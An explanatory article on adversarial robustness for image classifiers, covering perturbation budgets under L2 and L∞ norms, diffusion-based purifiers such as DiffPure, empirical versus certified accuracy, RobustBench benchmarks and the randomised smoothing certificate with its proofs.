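# Perturbation budgets and certified robustness for purified classifiers

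## What are a perturbation budget, a purified classifier and a certificate?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Much of it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign an image one label from a fixed list. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way to make neural networks mislabel images in 2013. They changed the pixels very slightly, in a carefully chosen pattern, so that a person would still recognise the picture at once.

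A purified classifier is a defence against an attacker's alterations to images. It consists of a purifier, which transforms each image to remove whatever an attacker added, followed by an ordinary classifier, which labels the result. The purifier today is usually a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to recover images from noisy versions. Claims about the robustness of these systems almost always come with a perturbation budget, a cap on how much the attacker may change the image. The strongest claims also come with a certificate, a proof that no change within the cap alters the label.

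### Images as vectors

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey-scale image of h by w pixels as a vector of hw numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which is why budgets often appear as fractions of 255.

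Most experiments on purified classifiers use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled photographs, and classification research mostly uses a version with 1,000 classes. Its images usually enter the classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, which is 49 times as many as for CIFAR-10.

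An attacker adds a perturbation δ (delta) to the original image x and submits x + δ to the classifier. The perturbation is a vector of the same length as x that lists the change to each value. If the classifier mislabels x + δ, then x + δ is an adversarial example. This definition assumes that δ is too small to change the correct label. If the attacker repainted a cat as a dog, for example, "dog" would be the correct label. A change too small to see can be enough. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier of the time, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

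### Norms, balls and budgets

To cap a perturbation one has to measure it, and the usual measures are the Lp norms. For a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry counts for more and more of the total, and in the limit only that entry matters: the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L0 "norm" does not come from the formula, and is strictly speaking not a norm, but the name has stuck. It counts the entries that changed at all. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changed.)

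An image of four grey pixels can be perturbed by making a small change to all four or a larger change to a single pixel.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both perturbations have an L2 norm of 0.2, since √(4 × 0.01) and √0.04 are equal. The concentrated change is twice the size of the spread-out one in L∞ and half its size in L1. An L∞ budget of 0.15 would therefore allow only the spread-out change, while an L2 budget of 0.2 would allow both.

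The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. The ball of radius ε around x contains all the images within that distance of x. The ball is round only in L2. For an input of two numbers, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball a circle and the L∞ ball a square (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, in *SoK*, a survey of certified defences).

Researchers fix ε before testing, and a few values are standard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight of its 255 steps. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.009 each, a little over two steps.

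### The threat model

A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies the attacker a defence is meant to withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They consider the threat model part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

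The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The attacker's capability, in nearly all work on purifiers, is direct control over pixel values within the budget. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its network weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read outputs. Anything in between is called grey-box access.

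Research on defences normally assumes white-box access, though few real attackers have it. The assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The defender may still keep some things secret, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues allow these to include random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input. A diffusion purifier draws new noise each time it runs, so a white-box attacker knows how the purifier generates its noise but cannot know the next draw.

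An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it targets. Against a purified classifier, it has to take the purifier into account, since a perturbation that fools the classifier alone may not survive purification. The same guide gives very little weight to tests with non-adaptive attacks, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

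### From PixelDefend to DiffPure

PixelDefend, an early generative purifier, relies on PixelCNN, a model that assigns a probability to any image. After training this model, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) found that adversarial images typically scored several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary ones, even when the two looked alike. PixelDefend therefore goes through a submitted image value by value, replaces each with the most probable value within a small distance of it, and passes the result to an unmodified classifier. Against the strongest attack tested on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 32% to 70%.

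Purification was appealing largely because it was convenient. A purifier learns from clean images alone and can be added in front of a classifier already in use. Adversarial training, the main rival defence, trains the classifier on adversarial examples, so someone has to choose in advance which attacks to train against and retrain the classifier.

As generative models changed, some later purifiers used generative adversarial networks, which build an image from a compact code. Others used energy-based models, which make an image more probable through many small random steps. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) report in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* that this typically takes more than 1,000 steps. Their own purifier used a network trained to remove Gaussian noise (random noise that follows the bell curve) and needed far fewer steps. On its own, it failed against a strong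 attack that estimated gradients through the whole purification process, but adding random noise to the image before cleaning it helped. They reasoned that noise much larger than the perturbation would "screen out" the perturbation and make the image more like the noisy ones the network had trained on.

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure, a defence built on this combination, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Diffusion models suited this defence because they are trained to remove Gaussian noise. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) credits Blau and colleagues with a very similar idea at the same time.

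### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model has a forward process, which gradually adds Gaussian noise to an image until only noise is left, and a reverse process, in which a neural network removes the noise step by step. To generate a new image, the model runs the reverse process from pure noise. DiffPure instead runs a small part of the forward process on the submitted image, then runs the reverse process from there.

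The forward part takes a single calculation. If x′ is the submitted image and z is a vector of standard Gaussian noise, the noisy image is

√α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the process runs longer. With the noise schedule in Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the full process has 1,000 steps. Stopping after 100 gives an α of about 0.9, so the purifier shrinks every pixel value to about 95% of what it was and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use. The reverse process then starts from this noisy image and works back until it reaches a clean-looking one, which goes to the classifier.

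This should remove an attack because, with enough noise, the denoising network receives much the same input whether or not anyone tampered with the image. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noised adversarial images and noised clean images move steadily closer together as the noise increases. But the noise also hides the image's own detail, and the network must reconstruct that detail from what it has learned about images in general.

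The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object. With no noise, the purifier returns the attacked image unchanged, and with too much, it may return a sharp, plausible picture of something else. Nie and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the L2 distance between the purified image and the original, equal to the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. The bound is never smaller than the perturbation, so it reflects the harm noise can do but not its benefit. The evidence for the benefit comes from experiments and from the result about distributions, which concerns images collectively and guarantees nothing for any single image.

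Experiments show this trade-off. As Lee and Kim increased the number of forward steps from 30 to 300 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on untouched images kept falling, while accuracy under attack rose up to 200 steps and then declined. Nie and colleagues found the same rise and fall under other attacks, with accuracy peaking between 7.5% and 15% of the way through the forward process, depending on the attack.

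Purifiers seem to restore the original image only rarely. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small local changes and finds that they mostly weaken a perturbation by smoothing it, and seldom reverse it. In audio, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) attributes most of the robustness to the added noise alone. If the same is true for images, the denoiser mainly turns the noisy image back into one that an ordinary classifier can handle.

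### Clean, empirical and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the system labels correctly. A defender would also like to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the system labels correctly under every perturbation in the ball. For neural networks of useful size, this can't be computed exactly in practice. The ball contains far too many images to check one by one, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for very small networks, meaning that no efficient method for it is known. Researchers therefore estimate the true robust accuracy from above and below.

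Empirical robust accuracy estimates robust accuracy from above. The researcher attacks each test image within the budget and counts those that the system still labels correctly. A successful attack produces an adversarial example, which proves that the system is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed, so the count can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. The overestimate is sometimes large. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞ fell from about 71% in its original evaluation to about 47% under the stronger attack of Lee and Kim.

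Certified accuracy estimates robustness from below. A certificate for an image is a proof that the system's label stays the same throughout a ball around the image, whose radius is called the certified radius. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least ε. Some methods of proof are exact, while others allow a small, preset chance of error, such as 0.1%. Either way, as Li and colleagues explain, when a method fails to certify an image, the image may be vulnerable or the proof may be too loose. Certified accuracy therefore tends to be too low, because it can leave out robust images.

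Suppose a system labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. Attacks within the budget break 25 of those, which leaves an empirical robust accuracy of 65%. A certificate covers 50 of the remaining 65 images, and the status of the other 15 is unknown, so true robust accuracy lies between 50% and 65%. This range could narrow if a better attack lowered the upper bound or a tighter proof raised the lower one.

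Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure only with attacks, so their robustness figures are all upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certificates for purified classifiers come mostly from randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and converts the margin of the vote into an L2 radius. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before the vote. On ImageNet, with an L2 budget of 0.5, they reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% and a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attacker can leave the input unchanged. So even without running an attack, we know that the system's robust accuracy at this budget is between 71.1% and 82.8%.

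## Why are robustness claims stated for L2 or L∞ perturbations within a fixed budget?

Researchers settled on norm budgets between 2013 and 2017. They first used the norm to measure how small a successful attack could be, and only later to limit the attacker.

### From the smallest perturbation to a fixed budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and looked for the nearest one to each image. For an image x and a wrong label l, they posed the problem

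minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where r is the perturbation, f the classifier and m the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps the result a valid image. There is no ε here. The search goes on until some perturbation works, and the finding is how large that perturbation had to be. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they settled for an approximate one.

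Many of the tests used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels. Depending on the classifier, an average distortion of 0.058 to 0.14 per pixel (a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but one classifier still got 51% of them right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the norm into a constraint and switched to L∞. An image file with 8 bits per value discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so they argued that a classifier should not treat two images differently if they differ by less than that at every pixel, which is a limit on the L∞ norm of the difference. They also showed that if a linear classifier has n weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in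 the right direction changes the score by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the perturbation's L∞ norm stays at ε.

Their experiments used perturbations well above storage precision. On MNIST they used an ε of 0.25, at which a simple classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the test images. They justified this by arguing that an MNIST pixel is roughly either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. Even in 2014, then, the size of the budget depended on a judgement about a particular dataset.

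Carlini and Wagner went back to minimising the size of the perturbation, with separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. They used that size to compare attacks and to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. The defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. Carlini and Wagner chose the three norms because earlier papers had used them, and because the designers of defensive distillation had claimed security under two of them. They said that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and declined to say which was best.

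The fixed budget became part of the definition of robustness with Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the defender's task as

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, which is high when the network does badly. E is the average over images, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss on an image the most. The outer minimum is adversarial training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the loss is low for every perturbation in S, no allowed attack can succeed, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Mądry and colleagues took S to be an L∞ ball, as a rough approximation of visual similarity, and left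 better measures to future work.

### What a norm ball makes possible

People have to judge whether a change alters an image's correct label, but an attack program tries far too many candidate images to ask anyone about each one. Robustness claims therefore rest on the assumption that the correct label never changes within a small ball around the original image. This assumption doesn't always hold even for small balls, and it clearly fails for large ones. Mądry and colleagues point out that once the ball's radius, ε, passes 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell a cat from a truck.

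Restricting perturbations to a ball makes finding the worst case an ordinary optimisation problem. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest and, if the result is outside the ball, moves it to the nearest point inside. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) described an attack of this kind for L∞.

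Both operations are cheap for L2 and L∞, which is a large part of why these two norms won out. To return to an L∞ ball, the attacker clips every entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. To return to an L2 ball, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. The best direction also has a simple formula. If g is the gradient, the list of how strongly the loss responds to each pixel value, then the best single step within the budget, treating the loss as linear, is

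- ε · sign(g) for L∞,
- ε · g / ‖g‖₂ for L2.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) gives attack formulas for L∞, L2 and L1 budgets. An L∞ budget caps the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount and needs only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. An L2 budget is shared across pixels, so the attacker does best to change each one in proportion to its influence. Under an L1 budget, the attacker does best to change only the few most influential pixels.

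Suppose a classifier for two-pixel images computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b, where b is a constant, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. An image scores 0.6, and the budget is 0.1. Under L∞, the attacker can lower x₁ by 0.1 and raise x₂ by 0.1. The score drops by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the label changes. Under L2, the attacker can do no better than to lower x₁ by 0.06 and raise x₂ by 0.08. The score drops by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, and the label stays "cat".

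That calculation is also a certificate. A perturbation with an L2 norm of ε can lower the score by at most 5ε, because 5 is the L2 norm of the weights (3, −4), so no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.6/5 = 0.12 can change the label. For L∞, the largest possible drop is 7ε, where 7 is the sum of the absolute weights, so the certified radius is 0.6/7, or about 0.086. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the sign step is also exactly the worst case for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. A deep network isn't linear, so its gradient only approximates how the score changes near the current input. Attackers therefore have to take many small steps, and proofs need more complex methods.

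A fixed L2 or L∞ budget sets exact limits on the allowed perturbations, so it can be possible to prove that a classifier withstands all of them. Nobody can prove this for every change a person would overlook, because nobody can write down the set of such changes. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie within that 0.4-point range.

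Attacks on larger networks leave more doubt, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball and PGD may not reach the highest one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose reported robust accuracy later fell from 47.0% to 44.0% under a much more varied set of attacks, while many other defences fared worse.

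### Where the standard budgets come from

A shared budget also lets researchers compare defences, provided they attack each one equally hard. Before 2020 they mostly did not, because each team chose and tuned the attacks on its own defence.

AutoAttack was an attempt to fix this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning by hand:

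- a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls
- the same algorithm with a different loss, because the usual loss can have a gradient of zero when a network is extremely confident
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 defended networks from recent papers. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks and more than 30 for eight.

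Croce and Hein tested each network at the ε already in use for it, which on CIFAR-10 was usually 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. The 8/255 budget goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who trained their CIFAR-10 network with an ε of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255. Croce and Hein tested only one L∞ network for ImageNet, at 4/255. The RobustBench leaderboards, launched later the same year, standardized these budgets. Croce and colleagues explain that they used thresholds from the literature, which are small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

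That reason justifies a small budget, but not 8/255 in particular over 6/255 or 10/255. The numbers are conventions, and papers don't always follow them exactly. Several networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard use 0.031, or about 7.9/255. For L2 on ImageNet, there isn't really a convention. Croce and Hein attacked a network at an ε of 3, whereas Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported certified accuracy at an ε of 0.5.

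These entries led the RobustBench rankings in 2026:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. An undefended network on the first of these leaderboards has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the most recent network on RobustBench dates from 2024.

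The L2 and ImageNet figures may be a little high because they are AutoAttack-only scores for networks with an add-on called MeanSparse. On the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard, a MeanSparse network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an adaptive attack lowers its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. An adaptive attack also lowers a MeanSparse network's score on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

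Diffusion purifiers aren't eligible for the RobustBench leaderboard, which accepts only classifiers that give the same output every time, have useful gradients, and don't run an optimisation loop on each input. A purifier that draws fresh noise breaks the first rule. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradients harder to use, and that no standard attack evaluates such defences reliably. RobustBench's notes list an exception for defences with a provable guarantee, such as randomised smoothing. Papers on purifiers have mostly kept the leaderboard's budgets anyway, so their results look comparable with those on the leaderboard even where they used weaker attacks.

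Croce and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a high rank, because robustness to small Lp perturbations is necessary but not sufficient, and these perturbations may not represent the threats a deployed system would face.

### One budget, or all of them?

The older approach of finding the smallest successful perturbation for each image gives more information than a test at one ε. Suppose the smallest L∞ perturbations that fool a classifier on four images are 2, 3, 6 and 9 steps of 1/255. Its robust accuracy is then 50% at 4/255, because two of the images need a larger perturbation, and 25% at 8/255. Robust accuracy at any other ε can be read from the same list, but not from the list's average. A classifier that needs a perturbation of 5 steps to be fooled on each of the four images has the same average, but its robust accuracy is 100% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

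A ranking of two defences at one budget can therefore be wrong at another. JEM-10, a randomised classifier that Croce and Hein attacked at two budgets, is a good comparison for the small verified network from the leaderboard.

| CIFAR-10, L∞ | Clean accuracy | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-10 | 91.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Five-layer verified network | 44.7% | at most 44.7% | 32.6% |

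At 4/255, JEM-10 is more accurate than the small network, whose robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 44.7%. At 8/255, JEM-10 is less accurate by more than 20 points. The result at 8/255 is secure because the small network's accuracy is proven, while stronger attacks can only lower JEM-10's. The result at 4/255 is less secure. JEM-10's reported accuracy there was 72.6% until AutoAttack cut it to 48.0%, and a stronger attack might cut it again. Even then, the two accuracy curves would have to cross somewhere below 8/255, because JEM-10 is twice as accurate with no perturbation.

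Plotting accuracy against ε also helps check the attack. One early defence reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7, and Mądry and colleagues could reject that number without running an experiment, since at that budget an attacker can turn every image the same grey. They also published curves for their own networks. Their MNIST network, trained with an ε of 0.3, held up well until 0.3 but lost accuracy sharply soon after, which a test at 0.3 alone would not have shown.

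Most papers report one budget partly because adversarial training requires choosing a perturbation set S in advance, and it is natural to test on the same set. Producing a full curve with a fixed-budget attack also takes more compute, because the attack has to be repeated at every ε.

Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation are also less reliable against purified classifiers. Such an attack stops at or just past the boundary between two labels, so if the classifier is random, the next run may well return the original label. Croce and Hein left FAB, an attack of this kind, out of their tests of randomised defences for this reason. An attack with a fixed budget can use all of it to push well past the boundary. Certificates don't have this problem. Randomised smoothing gives each image its own radius, so a single run yields certified accuracy at every ε.

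### The same ε on different pixel scales

The size of a budget depends on the scale of the pixel values. Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 for MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, and an ε of 8 for CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 budget is 0.031, about a tenth of the MNIST budget.

Three scales are common, and the standard CIFAR-10 budgets look different on each.

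| Pixel range | L∞ budget | L2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 0.5 |
| [−1, 1] | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 | 1 |
| [0, 255] | 8 | 127.5 |

If software turns each pixel value x into ax + b, it turns a perturbation δ into aδ. The shift b cancels because a perturbation is the difference between two images. Every Lp norm with p of at least 1 is therefore multiplied by |a|. For example, converting from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles each value and subtracts 1, so all distances double.

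Diffusion models usually work on [−1, 1] while most budgets refer to [0, 1], so it is easy to misjudge the robustness of a purified classifier. A radius computed on [−1, 1] must be halved before it is compared with a budget on [0, 1]. For example, a certified L2 radius of 0.8 on [−1, 1] is 0.4 on [0, 1], so it doesn't cover the standard budget of 0.5. The standard deviation of the noise must be halved too.

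Older papers need extra care because they may measure perturbations on different scales. Goodfellow and colleagues describe an ε of 0.007 on ImageNet as the smallest step of an 8-bit image. That step is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a 0-to-1 scale, but their figure applies after the network converts the pixel values. Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the root. For 784-pixel images, multiplying their distortions by √784 = 28 gives L2 norms, so 0.058 becomes about 1.6. When software divides each colour by a different number, as many classifiers require, no single factor converts an L2 radius because the ball becomes an ellipsoid. It is safest to measure the perturbation before that step.

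## How does added noise give a purified classifier a guaranteed radius?

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the submitted image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes a vote. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote. The certificate comes from calculating exactly how much the vote can change.

### The theorem

The base classifier, f, labels each noisy copy of an image x. A noisy copy is x + σz, where z is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x.

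Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which nearly all later work on certified purifiers relies. Suppose f gives the label A to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p_A, and gives each other label with probability at most p_B, where p_A is at least as large as p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ whose L2 norm is less than

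R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(s) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below s, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

All the other labels together have a probability of at most 1 − p_A, so it is always safe to use that value for p_B. Because the bell curve is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula becomes

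R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The radius is therefore large when the noise is strong and f still gives nearly all the noisy copies the same label. It grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can in principle turn x into any other image, so p_A can equal 1 only if f labels practically every image A.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) had already used noise to guarantee a radius, in a defence called PixelDP. The proof uses ideas from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without revealing any one person's data. For the same votes, PixelDP's guaranteed radius was much smaller than this one.

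### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

Suppose there are only two labels, "cat" and "dog", and f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as cats. An attacker then submits x + δ. The noisy copies of x + δ follow the same distribution as those of x, shifted by δ, and g still outputs "cat" if f labels more than half of them as cats.

The only known fact about f is its share of cat votes at x. The proof therefore considers every possible f with that share and looks for the one that loses the most cat votes when the cloud moves. The two clouds overlap, so the same noisy image u can come from either. Its probability density in the new cloud, divided by its density in the old one, is

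exp( δ·(u − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on u only through δ·(u − x), which measures how far u lies from x in the direction of the attack. When the cloud moves, images far ahead in that direction become more likely and images behind x become less likely.

The worst f assigns the cat label to the images that lose the most probability. The cat region starts with the images furthest behind x, in the direction opposite to δ, and extends forward until it contains a share p_A of the old cloud. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and its boundary is perpendicular to δ.

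No other f can give fewer cat votes at x + δ. Suppose we replace some images inside the half-space with images outside it. To keep f's share of the old cloud at p_A, the added images must have the same total probability under the old cloud as the removed ones. Every image outside the half-space has a higher ratio than every image inside, so the swap adds more of the new cloud than it removes, and the number of cat votes at x + δ goes up. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.

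The rest of the proof needs only one dimension. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations ahead of x, because that is the point with a share p_A of the curve behind it. The attack moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations towards the boundary. The share of cat votes at x + δ is therefore at least

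Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

This is more than a half whenever the expression in brackets is positive, which means whenever ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With more than two labels, the attack may also add votes for the runner-up. By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Setting the winner's lowest share equal to the runner-up's highest gives the general formula for R.

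Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the calculation depends only on the Euclidean length of δ. The result is therefore an L2 radius, and an L∞ guarantee takes more work.

The two-pixel linear classifier discussed earlier gave the image a score of 0.6, and its weights had an L2 norm of 5, so the image was 0.12 from the boundary. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy keeps the label "cat" with probability Φ(0.12/0.25) = Φ(0.48), or about 68%. The certified radius is 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that the two are equal for every two-class linear classifier, and that smoothing leaves such a classifier's labels unchanged.

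For other classifiers, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true one because their boundaries are not flat. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g gives the same label everywhere but the theorem certifies only a tiny radius. They also prove that certifying a larger radius requires more information about f than p_A and p_B, because for any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different winner at x + δ.

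### A second proof

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives the same radius differently. It uses Φ⁻¹ to convert each label's share of votes to standard deviations. For every base classifier, this converted share changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of L2 distance that the image moves, which makes it a Lipschitz function of the image. A perturbation δ can therefore lower the winner's converted share by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The two can't meet until the image has moved σ/2 times the initial gap between them, which is R.

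This version is easier to extend. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses it to let the noise level vary from image to image. This is risky in general because an attacker's perturbation might change the noise level and therefore the vote. The paper proves that the certificate still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball. In its system, one smoothed classifier chooses the noise level and another labels the image. Each has its own certified radius, and the system's radius is the smaller of the two.

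### Where the purifier fits

Neither proof depends on how f works. The function f may be a neural network of any size, and it may even give random answers, so a purifier followed by a classifier can serve as f.

In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman, Sun and colleagues proposed this combination to protect classifiers already in use. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images because they aren't trained on them, so p_A is low and the radius is small or zero. Cohen and colleagues had addressed this by training the base classifier on noisy images, whereas Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. For one standard ImageNet classifier, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 from 4% to 33%.

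Denoised Smoothing trains a separate denoiser for each noise level. The training either minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the original, or penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the two images differently. The second method needs the classifier's gradients, but training against substitute classifiers also worked. This made it possible to build certified versions of commercial image-labelling services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to their internals.

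Unlike in DiffPure, the purifier only has to remove the Gaussian noise of known strength that the defender added. It does not have to find or remove the attacker's perturbation. When the perturbation is small compared with the noise, most noisy copies of the attacked image could just as well have been noisy copies of the original. A purifier that handles those copies correctly for the original also does so for the attacked image, because they are the same inputs.

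So the proof doesn't assume that the purifier works. If the purifier spoils one noisy copy in a hundred, p_A is 0.99 and the radius is 2.33σ. If it spoils one in five, p_A is 0.8 and the radius is 0.84σ. If it spoils more than half, there may be no radius. But any radius that remains holds even against an attacker who knows every weight in the purifier and designs the perturbation around them.

The only condition is that the purifier must work from the noisy copy alone. PixelDP's guarantee likewise covers any computation after the noise, as long as no later layer uses the original input. The purifier can therefore round the noisy copy, clip it to the valid pixel range or run further rounds of noising and denoising. If it uses the submitted image again, it gets information that the noise was supposed to hide.

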